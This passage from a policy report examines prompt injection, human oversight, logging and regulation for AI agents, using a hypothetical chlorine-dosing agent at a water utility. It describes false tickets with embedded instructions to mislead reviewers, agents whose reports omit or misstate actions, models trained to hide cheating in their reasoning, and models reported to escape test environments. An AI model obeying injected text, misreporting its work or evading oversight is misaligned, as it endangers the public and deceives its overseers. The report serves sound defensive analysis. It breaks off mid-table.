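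Outside the laboratory, many people do not attempt a full review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. The chlorine agent could create the same problem with a request to write 0.8 to a numbered register. A control-room operator could judge that request better if the screen also showed the expected chlorine level at the first customer's tap.

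None of these recent studies took place in a control room. Trained staff know their plant and would live with the consequences of a mistake, so they should do better than paid testers. But they have other work to do during a shift, and they may see a malicious proposal only once in a career.

### When the agent writes the summary

The utility uses an agent partly so that nobody has to read fifty tickets. The control-room operator therefore sees the agent's account of the tickets, and an attacker who influences the agent can also influence that account.

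Suppose a false ticket claims that the chlorine analyser reads 0.3 milligrams per litre too low, and includes an instruction for the agent to describe the correction as routine and confirmed by maintenance. The reviewer then sees a proposal to lower the setpoint to 0.7, with the reason "analyser drift, confirmed by maintenance", and has no obvious grounds to refuse it. The agent has rewritten the attacker's claim in its usual style, removing any odd phrasing that might have looked suspicious in the ticket. The same text has misled both the agent and the reviewer, so the human check is no longer independent of the agent.

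*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that competitors managed this kind of deception thousands of times. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user saw an ordinary list of emails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries and attacks that wear reviewers down with requests.

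Agents' reports are incomplete even when nobody is attacking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions, such as opening a file to read it, were presumably not worth reporting. But when an agent departed further from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. If a dosing agent behaved like this, its shift summary would be least reliable on days when something unexpected happened.

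Anthropic designed its automatic checker to avoid this problem. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot talk the checker into a bad decision, but the checker sometimes lacks the information to determine why the agent chose an action. An early version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the checker on high-stakes infrastructure.

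A utility can copy part of this design by showing control-room operators the proposed value and the plant's own readings first, and the agent's explanation only on request. It should also show them the original ticket. The attacker may have written that text, but an operator can call the technician who supposedly wrote it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when people are unable to provide it. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In his view, people cannot perform the functions these policies give them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

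This could happen at the water utility after a bad dose reached customers. The vendor would point out that a person had approved the change, and the utility would show its written oversight procedure. The blame would fall on a control-room operator who had approved hundreds of proposals that week based on summaries the agent wrote.

The approval experiments strongly support Green's first premise in cases where people face many routine requests. His claim about blame is harder to test, but it fits the commission's objection to blaming Three Mile Island on operator error. Green's argument applies less well to other kinds of override. Ukrainian crews restored power by closing breakers by hand, and a switch that disconnects an agent works no matter how tired the person pressing it is, provided something else has revealed the problem.

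Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. He does not conclude that governments should remove people from decisions. A water utility should find such evidence of effective oversight easier to collect than many government agencies would, because a laboratory can measure the chlorine in a sample within minutes, while a court may never learn whether a prediction about a defendant was right.

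### Fewer and weightier approvals

Several AI companies want agents to ask people for fewer approvals. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, while Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. These companies also sell agents that are more useful when they interrupt people less often. Still, a calculation shows how people could catch more attacks by reviewing fewer actions.

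Suppose the utility's agent now handles pumps and tank levels as well as chlorine, and proposes 200 changes in a 12-hour shift. An attacker is behind two of them, or 1%. The control-room operator has to approve every change and performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the malicious proposals among the first 50 and 5% among the other 150. If the malicious ones are equally likely to come at any point in the shift, the share that he or she catches is

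(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 0.08.

That is 8% of two, or 0.16 a shift, which means about one catch every six shifts.

Now suppose software carries out small changes within fixed limits and sends only the 20 largest or strangest proposals to the control-room operator. An attacker usually needs a large change to do much harm, so assume that these 20 include 90% of the malicious proposals. With the same quick review, the operator catches 2 × 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.31 a shift, almost twice as many as before, with a tenth as many proposals to review.

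Reviewing fewer proposals also leaves more time for each. A control-room operator with 100 minutes for reviews can spend 30 seconds on each of 200 proposals, or five minutes on each of 20. With five minutes and an independent reading, the operator might do about as well as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, and catch 40%.

| | Approve everything | Approve 20, quick review | Approve 20, careful review |
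|---|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Malicious proposals that reach the person | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of those caught | 8% | 17% | 40% |
| Malicious proposals caught per shift | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The advantage depends on how well the software chooses the 20. If reviews are quick, asking less often catches more only when at least 47% of the malicious proposals reach the person (0.08 ÷ 0.17). If reviews are careful, 20% of them is enough. The number of malicious proposals does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies every result equally. But a 1% rate of malicious proposals is probably far too high for a real utility, and people may be worse at catching something they almost never see.

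Even with careful review, an average of 1.28 of the two malicious changes go through. Of these, 0.2 are small changes that nobody reviewed, and the fixed limits restrict the harm they can do. The other 1.08 are large changes that the reviewer approved. The utility therefore also needs an outer limit that blocks the most dangerous changes even when somebody approves them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar result in a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. In a second simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action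 among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred most harmless actions to the reviewer, and never when it referred about a quarter of them. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, so the results show the effects of such fatigue but not how fast real people tire.

An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives a reason for caution about human supervision. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to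 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

Participants in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Fewer requests evidently did not make them more careful. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a shift with 200. Still, it suggests that the utility should not count on extra vigilance just because staff get fewer requests. The gain is more certain when engineers change some "ask" rules to "never".

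### Independent readings and practice

A reviewer who has only the agent's account can do little more than judge whether it sounds reasonable. In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed a log that listed three items in an online shopping cart, although the cart on the screen contained two. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion from 1977 that plants wire their main readings directly to displays and use software only for the details. The water utility could put a second chlorine analyser on such a display. If the ticket about a faulty analyser is true, the two instruments should disagree by about 0.3 milligrams per litre. If they agree, the ticket is probably false, however convincing the agent's summary is.

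The utility could reduce anchoring by having staff enter their own estimate of a large change before they see the agent's. This takes time and can defeat the purpose of having an agent. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decision themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The method therefore suits the 20 weighty proposals better than all 200.

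Practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that staff control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. For chlorine dosing, choosing setpoints without the agent for half an hour a day would add little work. Staff need a simulator to practise for emergencies that nobody would create on purpose, but it can only include faults that its designers know about. She therefore argued that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because staff get so little experience of real faults. That spending would reduce the savings for an operator that bought an agent to cut staff costs.

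### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An operator can test how well its staff supervise an agent by planting bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the staff reject. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. Anthropic used the same method on its testers. At the water utility, software outside the agent would insert the planted proposals and block them from reaching the PLC, even if somebody approved them. The results would be the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to have before they rely on human oversight.

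Planted errors may also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of one visible failure fades quickly. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

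Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to hold people's attention, because they would stop trusting it. A utility can reduce this risk by planting few errors and telling staff afterwards which proposals were tests. But a small number of tests measures the miss rate imprecisely. If a control-room operator rejects all 20 planted proposals, the operator's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At one planted proposal a week, those 20 tests would take almost five months, and the utility would have to start again whenever it substantially changed the agent or the approval screen.

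## What documentation can and cannot show

An operator that tests its staff with planted errors has to record the results, or a regulator cannot tell whether the supervision works. Ewbank asks for two other records: a description of the override mechanisms and a log of every action an agent takes by itself. A law that demanded only "documentation" would be vague, because the word covers at least four records that different people need for different decisions.

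| Record | When the operator makes it | Who uses it | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and their permissions | Before use, with updates after every change | Security staff, inspectors | Which agents to restrict, or to disconnect during an attack |
| Risk assessment or safety case | Before use | The manager who approves the agent, the regulator | Whether to let this agent do this job with these permissions |
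| Log of inputs and actions | During use, automatically | Control-room staff, investigators | What to reverse and what to repair |
| Incident report | After something goes wrong | The regulator, vendors, other operators | Whether to change similar agents elsewhere |

An inventory lists every agent, the accounts and keys it uses, and what they allow it to do. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises organisations to compile this list beforehand and to work out what they can isolate without breaking everything else. Suppose a vendor warns the water utility that attackers are hijacking a certain model. With an inventory, staff can quickly see that two of their agents use that model and that one of them can change the chlorine setpoint.

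An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody adds an agent without listing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. An unlisted agent then won't work, so somebody will notice the omission and correct it.

A risk assessment describes what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the chlorine agent, the main claim might be that a hijacked agent cannot bring the chlorine in the water below a safe level. The evidence could include a test of the dosing limit using the agent's own credentials, and how long staff took to disconnect the agent in a drill. Writing the argument down can reveal a gap. In this example, the limit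 restricts the setpoint rather than the actual chlorine level in the water, so the utility also needs evidence that it would notice a faulty analyser.

Incident reports let one operator learn from another's problems. Staff at Three Mile Island might have acted differently if they had heard about the similar failure at Davis-Besse. For AI agents, the public record is still poor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which lack the logs, system details and tool information that investigators need to find a cause.

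Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, but an outsider cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. Another company would want to know this to judge whether its own agent had the same weakness. They recommend that reports include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and a description of the agent's tools.

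### A log entry for one setpoint change

Suppose the agent at the water utility reads a ticket with a false claim that the chlorine analyser's readings are 0.1 milligrams per litre too low. The agent proposes lowering the setpoint from 1.0 to 0.9, and the control-room operator approves. The next day, a hand test finds 0.9 milligrams per litre in the water instead of the 1.0 that staff expected. A useful log entry for the change would contain the following.

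| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Text read | The ticket, word for word, and a list of everything else the agent loaded |
| Source | A contractor's account, which logged in from outside the utility |
| Tool call | Set chlorine setpoint to 0.9 |
| Agent's identity | Dosing agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Approver | The control-room operator's name and what the approval screen showed |
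| Value before and after | 1.0 and 0.9, with the second value read back from the PLC |
| Time | Ticket filed 02:10, agent read it 06:00, operator approved 06:04, PLC accepted 06:04 |

The utility can use this entry to find the ticket behind the change and ask the contractor who supposedly filed it. If the contractor knows nothing about it, staff can search for every other change that followed text from the same account. They can also see whether the control-room operator had the original ticket on the screen or only the agent's summary. The value read back from the PLC confirms that the change took effect, and the timestamps show how long water left the plant with less chlorine. An ordinary SCADA log would show only that an authorised account had changed a value from 1.0 to 0.9.

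Timestamps from different systems show the order of events reliably only if the systems' clocks agree. If the ticketing system's clock runs ten minutes fast and the agent acts on a ticket immediately, the ticket will seem to have arrived after the change it caused. The same problem arises when several agents are involved, because investigators may have to combine their logs, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted in an early proposal for recording what agents do.

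Nobody could publicly explain a setpoint change at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. Somebody raised the sodium hydroxide from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). An employee saw it happen on screen and reversed it at once. Another remote session that morning had raised no concern because supervisors regularly logged in that way, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant*.

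The sheriff's office first described an intrusion by an unknown suspect. Two years later, the FBI told CyberScoop that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, and a former city manager said that an employee had made the change by mistake. The sheriff's office told the television station WTSP that its investigation was still open. No AI agent was involved. Everyone knew the values before and after the change, but those values were not enough to tell an attack from an accident. A record tying each remote session to a person and a device would have narrowed the possibilities, though an outsider with an employee's password could still have looked like the employee.

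### Why a log may not explain an agent's decision

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can store this text with the rest of the log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they show in any action. If the dosing agent wrote "the ticket tells me to describe this as routine", an investigator would have strong evidence of an injection.

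The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not match what had led to their answers. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, which can train a model to hide the cheating rather than stop. An injected ticket can also contain instructions about what explanation the agent should give. Investigators should therefore check the agent's stated reason as they would any other output, and never accept it as the finding.

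An investigator could instead run the agent again, with and without the suspicious ticket. One run of each proves little, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can respond differently to identical input. Suppose the utility runs the agent 100 times with the ticket and it lowers the setpoint in 60 of them. Without the ticket, it lowers the setpoint in 3 runs out of 100. The share of reductions that would not have happened without the ticket is then at least

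(0.60 − 0.03) ÷ 0.60 = 0.95.

The ticket therefore very probably caused the agent to lower the setpoint. If the agent had also lowered it in 40 runs without the ticket, the same calculation would give only 0.33, and the cause would remain uncertain. An investigator who tried the ticket once would have had a 40% chance of seeing no effect.

Even a result of 95% doesn't show that anyone attacked the utility, because a true ticket about a faulty analyser should also change the agent's advice, so somebody still has to test the analyser and talk to the contractor. The comparison also requires the same model, instructions and settings that the agent used on the day. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a record of these. An operator that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of it, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available.

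### Keeping logs readable and intact

Agents' logs grow quickly and are very repetitive. If the dosing agent runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and loads fifty 200-word tickets each time, it reads 2.88 million words a day. A year of that text takes up only about 6 gigabytes, but a person reading 240 words a minute would need 200 hours to read one day's log.

Most of those words are repeated copies of the same tickets. If the utility stores each ticket once and the log only refers to it, and ten new tickets arrive each day, the new text comes to 2,000 words a day, which a person can read in about eight minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend storage-efficient logging in general terms. For a narrow agent like this one, somebody might read the log if it is stored this way, but nobody will otherwise.

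Companies that develop AI models have a much harder version of this problem. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that these companies have so much data from test environments that they rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models there, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). An operator could use AI in the same way, but text planted in a log can mislead the model that reads it. According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), CISA's August 2026 advice on logging treats the output of such tools as derived data rather than as a record of events. CISA wants organisations to keep the original record alongside it so that a person can check the result.

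The agent must also be unable to change the log. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

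At the water utility, the software that passes the agent's commands to the SCADA system should therefore write the log. If the agent wrote its own log, it could leave things out even when nobody had attacked it. The coding agents did this when they reported only roughly one in eleven of their actions.

Engineers can make later tampering with a log visible by using hashes, short codes calculated from a text that change if anyone alters it. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so somebody who edited Tuesday's entry would have to recalculate the hashes in every entry since. If the utility also sends the latest hash to an outside party each night, the recalculated hashes will not match it. But hashes do not show that an entry was accurate or that the software recorded everything.

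The operator also has to decide how long to keep its logs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, a White House memorandum (Vought, 2026), requires US federal agencies to keep theirs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. AI vendors may keep data for a much shorter time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. A utility that discovered an injection after two months might find that only its own copy remained.

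### The October 2026 incident practices

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages, for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

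| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before the agent starts work again |
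| Report | 8. Work with those affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Publish information about the incident |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Several would suit a water utility, including sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, building a way to stop the agent quickly, defining severity levels in advance, and holding drills. The agencies also ask organisations to plan for near-misses, events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. If the dosing agent tried on its own initiative to reach the reservoir pumps and the gateway blocked it, the attempt could count as a near-miss.

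The practices are poorly suited to prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they count an attacker's injected text as an instruction. It would be a control incident if the dosing agent overrode its limits by itself, and the agencies' examples include agents that manipulate physical actuators. But an injection planted in a ticket would not qualify as the primary cause of a control incident, even if it made the agent override the same limits.

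*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May, classes prompt injection as a cybersecurity attack on an AI system and proposes separate guidance for attacks and malfunctions. Separate guidance makes sense for the experts who write it, because an attack calls for finding the attacker and a malfunction calls for fixing the agent. But a utility that finds a strange setpoint does not yet know whether an attack or a malfunction caused it. If its duty to report depended on the cause, it could wait for the investigation to finish or send the report to the wrong office. A rule based on the effect would avoid both problems. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent changed a process in a way that staff had not authorised, or whenever a limit blocked an attempt to do serious harm.

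A rule for reporting near-misses would need a threshold, since ordinary misjudgements also trigger safety limits. Joo and Kim's safety layer refused ten commands at one air-drying plant with no attacker present. If every operator reported every refusal, the regulator would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

### Paperwork, leaks and small utilities

The most serious objection to compulsory documentation is that operators may produce the documents without making their systems more secure. Something similar has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was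 safe and that the exercise had become paperwork. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work.

The Nimrod case is a good reason not to accept a document as proof of safety. A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for records that an inspector can compare with the plant. The inspector could look for running agents missing from the inventory, or make a small setpoint change and check whether the log records it completely. A safety case is harder to check this way, though an inspector can repeat the tests it relies on. The checklists in CISA's logging advice take a similar approach. According to Zorz, they cover whether an organisation's logs are usable and timely, and whether staff could tell if logging had degraded.

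Detailed records can also help attackers who steal them. An inventory shows which agent can write to which equipment, a risk assessment may describe weaknesses that the utility has not yet fixed, and logs contain the wording of every attack that worked. Some of this information is less dangerous than it looks. An attacker who learns that the dosing limit is 0.8 still cannot go below it, unless they also learn of a second route to the PLC that bypasses the limit.

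A regulator that collected inventories from every utility in the country would create a very attractive target for attackers. It could instead inspect the inventories on site and collect only incident reports, with sensitive details removed. Outsiders would then learn less, which was also the problem with the EchoLeak advisories. Investigators would therefore need a right to see the full logs after a serious incident.

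Small utilities may have no one to do this work, and even much larger organisations have struggled with logging rules. Vought's memorandum withdrew a 2021 logging mandate for US federal agencies. The mandate had improved the agencies' basic capabilities, but most found that some of its requirements were neither feasible nor worth the cost, such as keeping huge quantities of data with no clear use. A town water utility with no security staff would presumably find such requirements even harder to meet.

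The work of documentation depends on what the law requires a utility to record. A utility with one agent that can write one setpoint has a one-line inventory, and software can produce the log entries automatically. Reading the day's new tickets would take eight minutes, and incident reports should be rare. The safety case is the difficult part, because somebody has to judge whether the dosing limit suits the local water, and a vendor's template cannot do that. If the utility has nobody who can make that judgement and cannot hire an engineer who can, it should not give the agent write access. It could still use the agent for advice, with a shorter risk assessment and a simpler log.

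## What AI-specific guidance and law require

As of early December 2026, no AI-specific law in force in the United States appears to require a private water utility to defend its AI agents against prompt injection, let people override them, or log what they do. The most detailed texts on these subjects are voluntary guidance. Montana requires a written policy, a stricter bill in California stalled in committee, and the European Union has postponed the main duties its AI Act places on infrastructure. Operators in sectors such as electricity and pipelines must also follow general cybersecurity rules, but regulators did not write those with agents in mind.

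### Guidance from the security agencies

CISA and eight partner agencies published principles for AI in OT in December 2025, and the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. Neither document is binding. The December principles include a disclaimer that they impose no requirements and that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary".

The December principles mention prompt injection in a table of risks but recommend no defence specifically for it. They do recommend general measures, such as access controls and not giving the AI a permanent connection into the OT network, that would still limit the harm from a hijacked agent.

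The agencies are more specific about human control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to keep a way to return each process to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they switch back, and add the steps for bypassing or replacing it to their existing safety and emergency plans. These measures amount to override in the strict sense, including manual fallback. The agencies also recommend an inventory of AI components and a timestamped log of their inputs and outputs.

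Both worked examples in the December principles cover software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, not an agent that changes a setpoint. The agencies also note that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, so a utility cannot simply adopt a recognised standard for AI in a control room.

The May guidance has the opposite gap. It covers agents in detail, but in IT environments, and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. Its general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the version of the chlorine agent that writes setpoints, because a wrong dose can make people ill. The utility could reply that an agent confined to setpoints between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre is doing a low-risk task, and the guidance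 contains no threshold that would settle the argument.

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. The system's designers or the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies give system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. A water utility has to work out for itself which setpoint changes need approval, as it does with Ewbank's phrase "consequential decisions". The agencies also recommend live monitoring and the ability to interrupt a task and reverse it afterwards.

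The May guidance recommends defending against prompt injection by checking and cleaning inputs, filtering for malicious instructions, and setting a clear order of priority among the instructions an agent receives. The agencies describe input controls as a partial solution, which is consistent with the poor results of filters against adaptive attacks. Better evidence supports their advice on minimum permissions and on hard constraints that an agent cannot override. The guidance does not describe prompt injection as the "most persistent" threat to agents, although some summaries attribute that phrase to the agencies.

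The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. This recommendation fits the evidence badly, because one compromised agent in NRT-Bench was often enough to mislead the whole team. If three agents at the water utility all read the same false ticket, their agreement adds little assurance.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly. A regulator can copy it into a rule, an insurer can make it a condition of cover, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a utility took reasonable care. Until one of these happens, an operator can ignore both documents without breaking the law.

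### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) came out of an effort to restrain regulation. It allows state and local government to restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act also contains a section on infrastructure.

The bill as introduced would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to return the facility to human control. Legislators later replaced "shutdown capabilities" in its title with "a risk management policy" and changed the duty to match. The enacted law requires only a policy document, whereas an inspector could have tested the original duty by asking staff to disconnect the agent and run the plant without it.

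The duty is also light. The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's, which is itself voluntary. The Act also names "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. A plan that the operator prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The operator must write its policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. It does not have to send the policy to anyone, test it or update it, and the Act contains no penalty. The Act does not mention prompt injection, override or logs.

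The rest of Montana's Right to Compute Act could make stronger rules harder to adopt there. If a state agency required fixed limits on every agent that doses chlorine, and somebody challenged the rule as a restriction on computing, the agency would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public. The rule might well survive, since safe drinking water is probably a compelling interest and a limit on one setpoint is much narrower than a ban on agents. But the agency would have to justify it, whereas the Act expressly approves of requiring a risk management policy. The legislature could still pass a stricter law, because the Act is an ordinary statute.

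### California's SB 833

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833 went much further on human control but covered far fewer organisations. CalMatters' *SB 833* reproduces the bill's versions and records its progress. When McNerney introduced it in February 2025, it only declared an intention to stop AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight, and later amendments added the detailed duties.

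In its last version, from July 2025, the bill applied to an "operator", which it defined as a state agency responsible for running, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure. It would not cover most real water utilities, or the invented one if a city or a private company ran it. The bill required each agency to have a person monitor its AI system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. The agency also had to put at least one trained employee in charge of this oversight, assess its systems every year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology.

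The approval duty applied to every change, however minor. An agent that proposed 200 changes a shift would have needed 200 approvals, far too many to review carefully.

The exception could have solved this problem, or it could have made the rule ineffective. If the oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead. Those staff would have been the agency's own employees, and the bill did not state how often the reviews had to happen. The test also concerned disruption to the AI system, not to the infrastructure, so any agent that works faster than a person can read would arguably meet it, even if slowing the agent down would not harm the water supply.

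An earlier version had a narrower exception, covering only existing automated systems, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. Those systems would have been exempt from the oversight duty altogether, whereas the later version still required periodic review. Neither version limited what an agent could do between reviews.

SB 833's title refers to human oversight, but the bill did not require override in the strict sense. An agency did not have to be able to interrupt an agent, disconnect it or run the process without it. It could have complied with a screen and an approval button. The bill also did not require agencies to defend against prompt injection or keep a log of actions.

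The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it by 15 to 0 in July. By then McNerney had agreed to drop its most demanding part, a duty to report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) attributes this to concerns including possible conflicts with related bills. Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the bill, but the committee said that removing the duty appeared to meet their main objection.

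The deleted duty had covered private companies too. It applied to any entity whose conduct could materially affect the safety, security or operation of critical infrastructure.

| Type of event | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| Continuing urgent threat to public health or safety | 4 hours |
| Death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Significant disruption or compromised data | 72 hours |
| Anything else on the list, such as a failure that needed manual intervention to prevent harm | 14 days |

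The duty depended mainly on an event's effects, not its cause, so it would have avoided the gap in the federal incident practices of October 2026. Reports also had to describe how well human oversight had worked, evidence that is now scarce.

Two details weakened the reporting requirement. The four-hour deadline ran from the first business day on which the organisation knew or should have known of the event, so an injection discovered on a Saturday might not have counted as detected until Monday. The penalty for failing to report was at most $500 for every seven days, or about $26,000 a year, which a large company could have treated as a minor expense.

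Cost became the main issue in the next committee. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), the remaining duties could together cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year.

| State body | First year | Each later year | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | Three posts, training and a tracking system |
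| Office of Emergency Services | $4.6 million | $2.6 million | Six posts, training, and software for monitoring AI |
| Department of Forestry and Fire Protection | No estimate | No estimate | Assessments and reports, possibly costing hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |

These figures are the agencies' own forecasts, and agencies have some reason to estimate high when a bill would give them new work. The fire department reported that it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not estimate the cost. The figures are also a poor guide to what a water utility would pay, because much of the money would have gone to state-wide training and real-time monitoring of many systems. A utility with one agent and one setpoint could use staff who are already watching the plant.

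The Appropriations Committee put SB 833 on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills, on 20 August 2025, and postponed a hearing set for later that month. On 13 August 2026 it held the bill "in committee and under submission", so the bill did not go to the full Assembly. The bill's compliance deadline, 1 July 2026, had already passed. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so a supporter would have to introduce a new bill. The committee gave no reason on the record for its decision, though cost is a plausible one.

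### The EU AI Act

In support of SB 833, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the human oversight duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act applies directly in every member state, to private companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

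The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A water utility that buys a finished dosing agent is normally a deployer. If the utility builds the agent itself on an open-weight model, it is likely to be the provider as well, and would then have to meet the design duties.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
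|---|---|---|
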